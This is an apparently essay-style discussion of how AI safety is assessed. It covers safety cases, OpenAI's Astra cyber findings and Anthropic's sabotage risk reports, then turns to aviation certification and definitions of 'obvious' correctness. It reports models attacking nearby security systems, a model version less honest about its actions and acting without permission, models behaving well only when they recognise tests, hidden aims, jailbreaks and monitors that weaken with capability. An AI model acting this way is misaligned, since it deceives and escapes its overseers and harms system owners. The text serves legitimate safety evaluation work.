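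Suppose a company wants its programmers to use a new model, and the main danger is that the model will break into computers it has no permission to use. The table shows a short safety case, with invented figures, and the decisions an assessor would still have to make.

| Part of the case | Evidence | What the assessor must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the risk of a break-in is acceptably low | The two sub-claims | Whether they cover every likely route to a break-in, and how much risk is acceptable |
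| Sub-claim 1: the model rarely attempts a break-in | It made no attempt in 300 test tasks that a break-in would have made easier | Whether the tests are enough like the programmers' real work |
| Sub-claim 2: a monitor stops any attempt before it does harm | The monitor stopped all 150 attempts that engineers staged | Whether the model's own attempts would be as easy to spot |
| Objection: the model behaves well only when it recognises a test | In reply, the company finds that the model's written reasoning rarely mentions tests | Whether the model could recognise a test without mentioning it |

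Applying the zero-failure bound used for driverless cars to the test results gives two limits, each with 95% confidence. The model attempts a break-in on fewer than 1% of tasks (3 in 300), and the monitor misses fewer than 2% of attempts (3 in 150). If both limits hold in real use, the monitor will miss an attempt on fewer than 2 tasks in 10,000. A company that runs 5,000 tasks a day could still have almost one missed attempt a day. To lower the limit to one a year, the engineers would need about 5,700 clean tests and 2,900 staged attempts, and the assessor has to decide whether to demand them.

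The objection in the last row would defeat the case even if every figure in the case were right. If the model behaves well only in tests, we can't use the 300 clean results to estimate how often it would attempt a break-in once deployed. The whole case would then depend on the monitor, and a model that can recognise a test might also be able to disguise its attempts.

Tests can also mislead by leaving out situations that arise in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began to use it. Pre-deployment tests had not revealed these failures. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

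Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe. The example suggests that this is partly because a critic can object to a particular row of the table. This is harder with a long list of test scores that nobody has connected to a claim.

### What OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

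On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced it "cannot rule out" this level for its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

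Acting on this kind of doubt is sensible, but testing can never strictly rule out a dangerous ability in any capable model. OpenAI had rated earlier models High rather than Critical, so it must have considered some evidence good enough to rule out Critical. People therefore had to decide when the doubt became serious.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control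 of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

These attacks are strong evidence because other experts can repeat them. The experts still had to infer from a browser, an operating system and a few other targets that Astra could attack "many" critical systems. This is a fairly small step, and getting it wrong would probably have led only to unnecessary precautions.

OpenAI's second verdict, that its safeguards were good enough for release, required much more judgement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nobody can directly measure how often a model will cause harm on that scale, so OpenAI measured smaller things.

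For example, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get around a model's safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker tried ten independent tricks on Astra, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. The real risk should be lower because OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse, but an assessor would need to know how often the model and these programs fail together.

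OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack nearby security systems instead of solving its assigned task, as OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. With the usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra had clearly improved, since a model that attempted attacks as often as Sol would get through ten tests without one only about once in 3,700 times. But a tendency that appears once in 1,000 tasks would probably not show up in several hundred tests. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions, so an assessor would want to know how closely the tests resembled the training.

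OpenAI made both decisions about Astra itself, although it had said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. A company can still decide against releasing its own product. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. The new version was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to act without permission.

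### Anthropic's "very low" risk

Anthropic publishes an overall verdict on misalignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was "very low but not negligible". The report excludes threats that come mainly from people who intend harm, so its verdict covers only part of the model's safety.

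Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is organised much like a safety case. One of its claims about sabotage covers what to expect before testing, based on earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model, and another covers the results of the alignment tests. The first claim matters because the tests alone could not support a verdict of "very low" risk. If testers miss a hidden aim half the time, finding none is reassuring mainly to people who already thought one unlikely.

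Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, released in July, partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argues that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 similarly concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

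This reasoning saves time and is sound for harms that require more ability than the new model has. But a less capable model can be worse aligned, as GPT-6.1 Astra was compared with its predecessor, so Anthropic also needed the separate finding about alignment. If that finding came from the same kinds of test as the assessment of Fable 5, it could share any mistake in that assessment.

The comparison also depends on how the company measures ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses an internal model that scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on a general index, which is about a month of progress. He also points to a big improvement over an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An assessor who cared mainly about AI systems doing research might therefore reject the index as a guide.

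On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The change was probably clerical, but it shows that verbal ratings can be imprecise. A reader can't tell from "very low" whether to expect one catastrophe from a thousand such models or one from a million.

A verdict must also specify which safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A finding about Fable's risk of misuse would not apply to Mythos, just as the seL4 proofs do not apply to every configuration of the kernel.

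### Safety cases for training

The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, before anyone had decided to release the model, so a safety review at release would have come too late. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that developers would prepare before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The guidelines do not cover internal use or public release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

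Under the guidelines, developers should reduce misbehaviour through training, contain the model and monitor what it does. They should track whether the model recognises tests and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the programs that grade the model, so that it does not learn to conceal its intentions during training. Records of its actions should go into storage that nobody can alter.

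IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and that any of them could veto the training run. The reviewers would include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

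Separate vetoes help if the managers judge independently, but they all work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops. In the article on Astra 6.1, thezvi suggests giving the board and technical staff vetoes too. He also wants prevented break-ins to count as incidents, which would give assessors more evidence than counting only successful ones. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

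By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are somewhat separate from the team that built the model, but neither is an independent auditor.

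### Who must assess a model

Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety policy (verification) or whether the policy is good enough (validation). Verification is easier to do consistently. But if the policy requires only that risk be "sufficiently" low, an auditor can confirm that the company held the required meeting without learning whether it judged the risk correctly.

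California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it leaves the assessment to them. California's auditor registry can help identify qualified auditors, but it does not specify how much evidence they should demand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the California act and the European Union's AI Act. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model will evade oversight, to some it uses internally.

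The European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require safety measures and fine developers. These powers let a public authority disagree with a developer's verdict, but the Commission does not have to approve each model before release. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no company has to accept an assessor's decision under it.

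In September, OpenAI called for international standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The article on Astra 6.1 reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to create a standards body by early 2027.

OpenAI's leaders then proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published perplexity values come from internal code,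 so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### How aviation credits formal proof

Aircraft regulators have had decades to work out how much evidence to demand for software. The main standard, DO-178C, grades software by how much harm a failure could do. Level A, the strictest, is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. Developers of Level A software must meet 71 objectives, such as showing that every requirement has been tested, and people independent of the developers must check 30 of them.

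A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal proof to meet some of these objectives. For example, a proof that a function returns the right value for every input can replace many individual tests. Developers must justify the proof's assumptions and explain why the method is sound. They must still test the finished software on the aircraft's hardware, since the proof may not describe that hardware accurately.

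The applicant first proposes how it will meet the standard, and the aviation authority decides whether to accept the plan and, later, the results. A proof therefore counts as evidence in a larger case. The authority need not check every step of the proof, but it must agree that the proof supports the applicant's claim.

Level A relies on a disciplined process and on experience with similar software, not on testing to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Frontier AI has much less of that discipline and experience. A programmer can trace each line of aircraft software to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the weights of a language model.

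Certification did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft's flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software worked as designed, but the design rested on poor assumptions about the sensor and about how pilots would react. The US Federal Aviation Administration had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Official approval offers limited protection if the regulator depends on the applicant for most of its judgement.

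### Automated auditors

AI systems could take over some of the assessment. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to escape the environments where it trains new ones. Engineers can fix any gap a model escapes through, but a failed attempt is strong evidence that the environment is secure only if the model is good at finding gaps.

Anthropic measured this sort of skill in 2025 with a model that its researchers had given a hidden aim. Three of four human teams found the aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its training data or weights, did not. An AI agent later found the aim in 13% of its investigations of the same model, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

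Even at the higher figure, a clean audit would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden aim, and that an auditor finds it 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, the auditor would pass the 900 without a hidden aim and 58 of the 100 with one. A clean audit would therefore lower the risk that a model has a hidden aim only from 10% to about 6% (58 of 958).

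Planting known flaws in models is a good way to validate an auditor if the test also includes sound models. The harder problem is that natural flaws may differ from the planted ones. An auditor built from the same model as the system it examines may also share its blind spots. Aviation has a comparable rule for ordinary tools. If a tool replaces a check and nobody verifies its output, developers must first qualify it by showing that it is reliable enough for that use.

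Monitoring may also become less reliable when people need it most. OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable, so it proposes that the requirements for passing the first capability limit focus on whether developers can monitor the model. A monitor can catch a model much more easily if the model writes down its intention to cheat.

Human assessors are a weak standard too. A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and assessors may have little time to read it, since OpenAI had a successor to Astra ready for a release decision within a month. Earlier comparisons among physicians and among conference reviewers found that experts often disagree about the same work. Human auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them. An automated auditor can read every page, apply the same instructions to each model and repeat the audit whenever a developer changes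 something.

An automated audit still has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses the auditor, writes its instructions and sets the passing score. A regulator could test each auditor on a secret collection of flawed and sound models, replacing the models before developers learned to recognise them. It could then publish the auditor's error rates without revealing the test. The regulator would still have to decide how many flaws an auditor may miss and judge whether its collection resembles the models that companies will soon release.

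## What could count as obvious correctness

Mathematicians already have a vague feeling for which arguments are correct, and a precise definition of correct reasoning should match it. In a 1953 logic textbook, J. Barkley Rosser asked anyone who offers such a definition, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" De Millo and colleagues opened an early version of their paper on program proofs with this question and Rosser's remark that the mathematician's intuition is "the final authority".

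The same question applies to a demand that a system be "obviously correct". Nobody can prove that a definition of "obvious" matches what people mean, because the proof would need a precise statement of what they mean. But people can test a definition by looking for cases where it departs from their intuition.

The word "obvious" also has several meanings. Mizrahi, in *What isn't obvious about 'obvious'*, lists dictionary senses that range from "perfectly clear" to merely likely. As a standard for correctness, "obvious" could mean that a person can see that something is right, that it meets a fixed rule for obviousness, that a quick check confirms it, that independent judges agree on it, or that later events show it was right.

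### Obvious on inspection

Tony Hoare said that software can be designed to be so simple that "there are obviously no deficiencies", or so complicated that "there are no obvious deficiencies". He thought the simple kind was far harder to produce. Earlier in his career, his team had failed to deliver a large software system, and a senior manager told him he had let his programmers do things he didn't understand. Hoare then stopped allowing anything he did not understand, so his software had to make sense to one particular person, the one responsible for it.

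In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made a similar demand of mathematical proofs. He thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and be convinced. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had recently proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and nobody could survey that part of the proof. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was changing what "proof" meant. The seL4 proof would also be hard to survey, since reading its 200,000 lines at ten seconds each would take about 69 eight-hour days.

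A proof may be short enough for a person to read but still too long to check reliably. A reader who misjudges one step in 10,000 on average has about a 37% chance of checking a 10,000-step proof without a mistake.

Whether people find something obvious also depends on how it is presented. In *Observations on Cognitive Judgments*, McAllester (1991) compares two facts about an empty chessboard. Anyone who knows the rules can see that a king can reach every square. A knight can too, but McAllester points out that this is not obvious. One example makes it much easier to see. A knight in the corner, a1, can go to c2, then a3, then b1, so it reaches the neighbouring square in three moves. Similar detours work everywhere on the board, so a knight can eventually go wherever a king can.

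Inspection fails when a mistake looks right. Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years, and De Millo et al. report that many well-known mathematicians later rediscovered it and convinced their colleagues that it was correct.

A machine cannot apply this standard for us. It can measure things that often go with simplicity, such as length, but length is a poor guide. The Collatz procedure fits in one sentence, yet mathematicians have not proved whether it always reaches 1, despite decades of work.

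An author's assurance that something is obvious is also no substitute for checking it. Mizrahi found that an average of 33% of mathematics articles and 48% of philosophy articles contain "obvious" or a related word. In logic journals, the use of such words correlated with words of certainty such as "necessarily", but also with hedges such as "seem". These correlations may exist only because all these words became more common over the years.

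### Obvious by rule

Around 1980 the logician Martin Davis (not the Davis behind Milawa) worked with a proof checker at Stanford. According to *Martin Davis* (2025), an overview of his work, he was irritated at having to spell out many tiny steps to justify obvious inferences. An undergraduate then added an "obvious" command to the checker, based on a theorem-proving method Davis had devised earlier.

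Such a command needs a rule for which inferences to accept. Davis proposed one in 1981, and Piotr Rudnicki followed in 1987 with a definition that a program could apply directly. Alama's summary in *Escape to Mizar from ATPs* (2012) is roughly that an inference is obvious if it needs at most one instance of each premise and otherwise uses only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". An instance replaces the premise's variables with particular things.

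Suppose the premises are P(a) and "for every x, if P(x) then P(f(x))". For example, let a be 0, let P(x) mean that x is even, and let f(x) be x + 2.

1. To show P(f(a)), that 2 is even, we use the general premise once, with x = 0. This inference is obvious.
2. To show P(f(f(a))), that 4 is even, we have to use the general premise twice, with x = 0 and then x = 2. This inference is not obvious.
3. If we first write down "2 is even" as a separate step, we need only one more use of the general premise to reach 4. Each of the two steps is then obvious.

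The limit of one instance is a choice. A limit of two would make it obvious that 4 is even, but not that 6 is. Harrison explains in *A Mizar Mode for HOL* that users of Mizar, a proof checker in this tradition, can get round the limit by listing a premise twice, which lets the checker use it twice.

Most people would find it obvious that 4 is even, so the rule is too strict here. It is also much too generous in other cases, because taken literally it makes the solution of every sudoku puzzle obvious, even though a person might need an hour to find it. We can write the puzzle as a long list of statements about particular squares, such as "the top left square is not both 3 and 4". These statements have no variables, so each has only one instance, and the solution follows from using each statement at most once.

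To avoid both problems, Mizar's designers wanted its checker to accept inferences that are neither too strong nor too simple for people, according to *Mizar Proof Structure*. But *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) reports that steps obvious to the people writing proofs are often not obvious to the checker, and vice versa. Mizar comes with a tool that finds references an author could delete without breaking the proof, but the developers leave the deletions to the author because a shorter proof may be harder to read.

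Mizar also departs somewhat from the published definitions. According to *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023), the checker tries general premises one at a time and then in pairs. An inference that uses three general premises once each might therefore be obvious by Davis's definition but fail in Mizar.

People can misapply even a precise rule. Alama gives an example whose premises amount to saying that every L is a D, and that if anything is both an L and a D, then nothing is a D. The conclusion is that if anything is an L, nothing is a D. He presents this inference as one that no single choice of instances can justify, but his own repair uses one instance of each premise. The inference therefore appears to meet his definition, though Mizar may reject it for some other reason. A program that applied the definition could settle whether the inference meets it.

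Harrison wrote a more powerful prover to fill in obvious steps in another system, HOL, and thought it was, if anything, too powerful. It can prove a puzzle like this one in one step, though slowly. Suppose there is a direct bus or train from every town to every other, and trains run in both directions. If direct buses run from one town to a second and from the second to a third, then a direct bus also runs from the first to the third, and the same is true of trains. Then either direct buses run from every town to every other, or direct trains do. Few readers would call this obvious. Harrison expected that some readers might not find the "obvious" steps obvious, and suggested letting them choose how much detail to see.

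### Obvious by a cheap check

If we look for the factors of 8051 by trying the prime numbers in order, 22 of them fail before we reach 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97 = 8051, takes one multiplication. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), can find the factors immediately. How hard the factors are to find therefore depends on who is looking, but the check is easy for everybody.

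A machine can apply this standard very well. The person relying on the answer only has to understand the check, so a checked proof from an unreliable language model can be as good as one from a famous mathematician.

The check may still test the wrong thing, as when a specification accepts 1 × 8051 as a factorization of 8051. Many claims also can't be checked quickly. To confirm by simple division that 8053 has no factors except 1 and itself, we have to try all 24 primes up to 89. Mathematicians know faster methods for large primes, but nobody has a generally fast way to confirm that a program never fails.

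"Easy to check" also needs a limit. Computers checked cases in the proof of the four colour theorem that no person could have checked by hand in a reasonable time. The result was easy to check only for someone who already trusted the programs and had the machines to run them.

### Obvious by agreement

We need a threshold for how much agreement among judges makes an answer obvious. Suppose we call an answer obvious if at least 95% of competent judges, working separately, would give it. Eight unanimous judges are too few to show that an answer meets this threshold. If only 69% of judges would give the answer, eight judges chosen at random would still all give it about 5% of the time. We would need 59 judges who all give the answer to claim with 95% confidence that it meets the threshold, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound for driverless cars.

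MYCIN's evaluators would have failed a much easier test. A two-thirds threshold would have left 53 of the 100 situations they judged undecided.

The judges must also be independent. De Millo and colleagues discuss a test for prime numbers by the computer scientist Michael Rabin that shows how much independence can help. In the usual version, a program chooses a number at random and uses it to test whether another number, N, is prime. If N is prime, it always passes, but if it isn't, it passes at most a quarter of the time and would pass 20 independent tests less than once in a trillion attempts.

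Human judges cannot match this, because they share teachers, textbooks and habits of thought. If one question in 100 misleads all of them, even a panel of a thousand will be wrong on at least 1% of questions. A machine can count the votes, but somebody has to choose the judges and the threshold.

A bare majority of proofs may not persuade anyone. When the American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results, a third group's proof supported the American result. De Millo and colleagues still considered that result much less certain than familiar theorems. One of the Americans found the experience so unsettling that he gave up mathematics.

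### Obvious by outcome

Sometimes it becomes obvious whether a decision was right only after its outcome is known. When the radar at Thule reported an attack, waiting to see whether missiles arrived would have shown whether the report was correct, but too late for anyone to respond. Outcomes are more useful when the same kind of decision recurs many times and single failures are tolerable. Once somebody has defined what counts as a failure, a machine can count the failures.

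Good outcomes can also make bad reasoning look correct. Kempe's proof was wrong, but his conclusion was true, so nobody who relied on the four-colour theorem during those eleven years could have found a map that needed five colours. De Millo and colleagues see standing bridges as impressive evidence that engineers believe the theorems they use. But a standing bridge is weaker evidence that a particular calculation was right, because engineers add safety margins that can hide a small error.

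### What is obvious in each case

None of the systems examined so far is obviously correct as a whole, but for most of them, some narrower claim meets one of these standards.

| Case | What is obvious, and in what sense | What is not obvious |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's prescriptions | Nothing, for the difficult cases, because the specialists agreed too little | Which drugs were best |
| Benchmark answers | Whether an answer matches the key (cheap check) | Whether the key is right |
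| Waymo's cars | That they injure fewer people than human drivers do (outcome) | Whether they kill fewer |
| seL4 | That each step of the proof follows (rule) | Whether a particular machine meets the assumptions |
| ACAS Xu networks | That a counterexample breaks a property (cheap check) | Whether a verifier's claim of proof is right |
| Lean's kernel | That a kernel accepting a proof of False is broken (inspection) | Whether other faults remain |
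| lean-zip | What the round-trip theorem promises (inspection) | Whether the parts without proofs are safe |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | That it proves the published statement (cheap check, with broad agreement) | Why the argument works |
| Frontier models | That a model can carry out a particular attack (cheap check) | Whether its safeguards are good enough |

For the ACAS Xu networks, Lean's kernel and frontier models, a fault or a danger is obvious because one example is enough to show it. Waymo's record is the only entry in the middle column that directly shows a system doing what the public wants from it.

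### Ambiguity as the opposite

An obvious specification is the opposite of an ambiguous one. A specification is ambiguous if, for some input, one competent reader would accept an output that another would reject.

Suppose a factory's specification reads "the alarm must sound within five seconds of the temperature rising above 80 degrees". The temperature rises to 81 degrees for two seconds and then drops. One engineer thinks the alarm must still sound, because the temperature did rise above 80. Another thinks it may stay silent, because the danger has passed. No proof about the alarm's program can settle whether a silent alarm is correct, because they disagree about what the specification requires.

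A loose specification allows several outputs, but it isn't ambiguous if every reader understands which outputs it allows. For example, a specification might let a clerk list two payments from the same customer in either order. A specification can also be unambiguous and wrong. Everyone who reads "the output list is sorted" carefully will agree that it permits an empty list, even when the input list has items in it.

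Formal text can also be ambiguous to a reader who sees only part of it. Harrison gives the example of a proof that starts with "take m" and then shows that m ≤ m. These lines could prove that some number is at most m, or that some number is at most itself. Somebody who saw only those lines could not tell which, but the program also has the statement of the theorem.

Lack of ambiguity is a more practical standard than obviousness because a single input can show that a specification is ambiguous. A developer could separately ask ten engineers what the specification requires in the same hundred borderline situations, and rewrite it wherever their answers differed. If two of them wrote formal versions, a program could search for an input on which the two versions disagree, such as the two-second rise in temperature.

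Somebody also has to decide which readers are competent. No specification will count as ambiguous if we dismiss everyone who reads it differently from its author, and almost every specification will if we include readers who don't know what a thermometer is. A sensible choice is the people who will build, check or rely on the system, but they may be hard to identify in advance.

### Whether a definition removes judgement

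A definition of obviousness mostly records a judgement that somebody made earlier. Davis decided that using a premise once was obvious and using it twice was not, and a program can now apply that rule to millions of inferences without his involvement. This is useful because the program treats every proof alike and anyone can examine the rule, but the program will also repeat any mistake in the rule.

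When the rule and people's intuition conflict, somebody has to decide which to follow. If a checker rejects the step from 0 to 4, its developers can raise the limit or tell users to write an extra line. Raising the limit treats intuition as the final authority, as Rosser recommended. Asking for an extra line gives "obvious" a technical meaning that users have to learn.

A definition can match an intuition so well that few people question it. By 1936, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post had each proposed a precise account of what a person can calculate by following fixed instructions. Their accounts looked very different but cover the same functions. This agreement is strong evidence, though not proof, that the definitions capture the informal idea. *Martin Davis* reports that Davis was strongly convinced by Turing's and Post's analysis, but would not completely rule out a future physical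 device that produced something uncomputable.

Definitions of obviousness have not converged in this way. Davis's definition, Mizar's checker and Harrison's prover each count different steps as obvious, and McAllester's chess example suggests that a single hint can change what counts. This matters little for proofs, because a valid step is still valid when it isn't obvious, and a reader can ask for more detail.

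It would matter much more for a rule about which medical advice is "obviously safe". MYCIN's specialists often disagreed about which prescriptions were acceptable, so whoever wrote the rule would have to take sides. A program could then apply it perfectly, but a patient who saw only the program's result couldn't tell that the specialists had disagreed.
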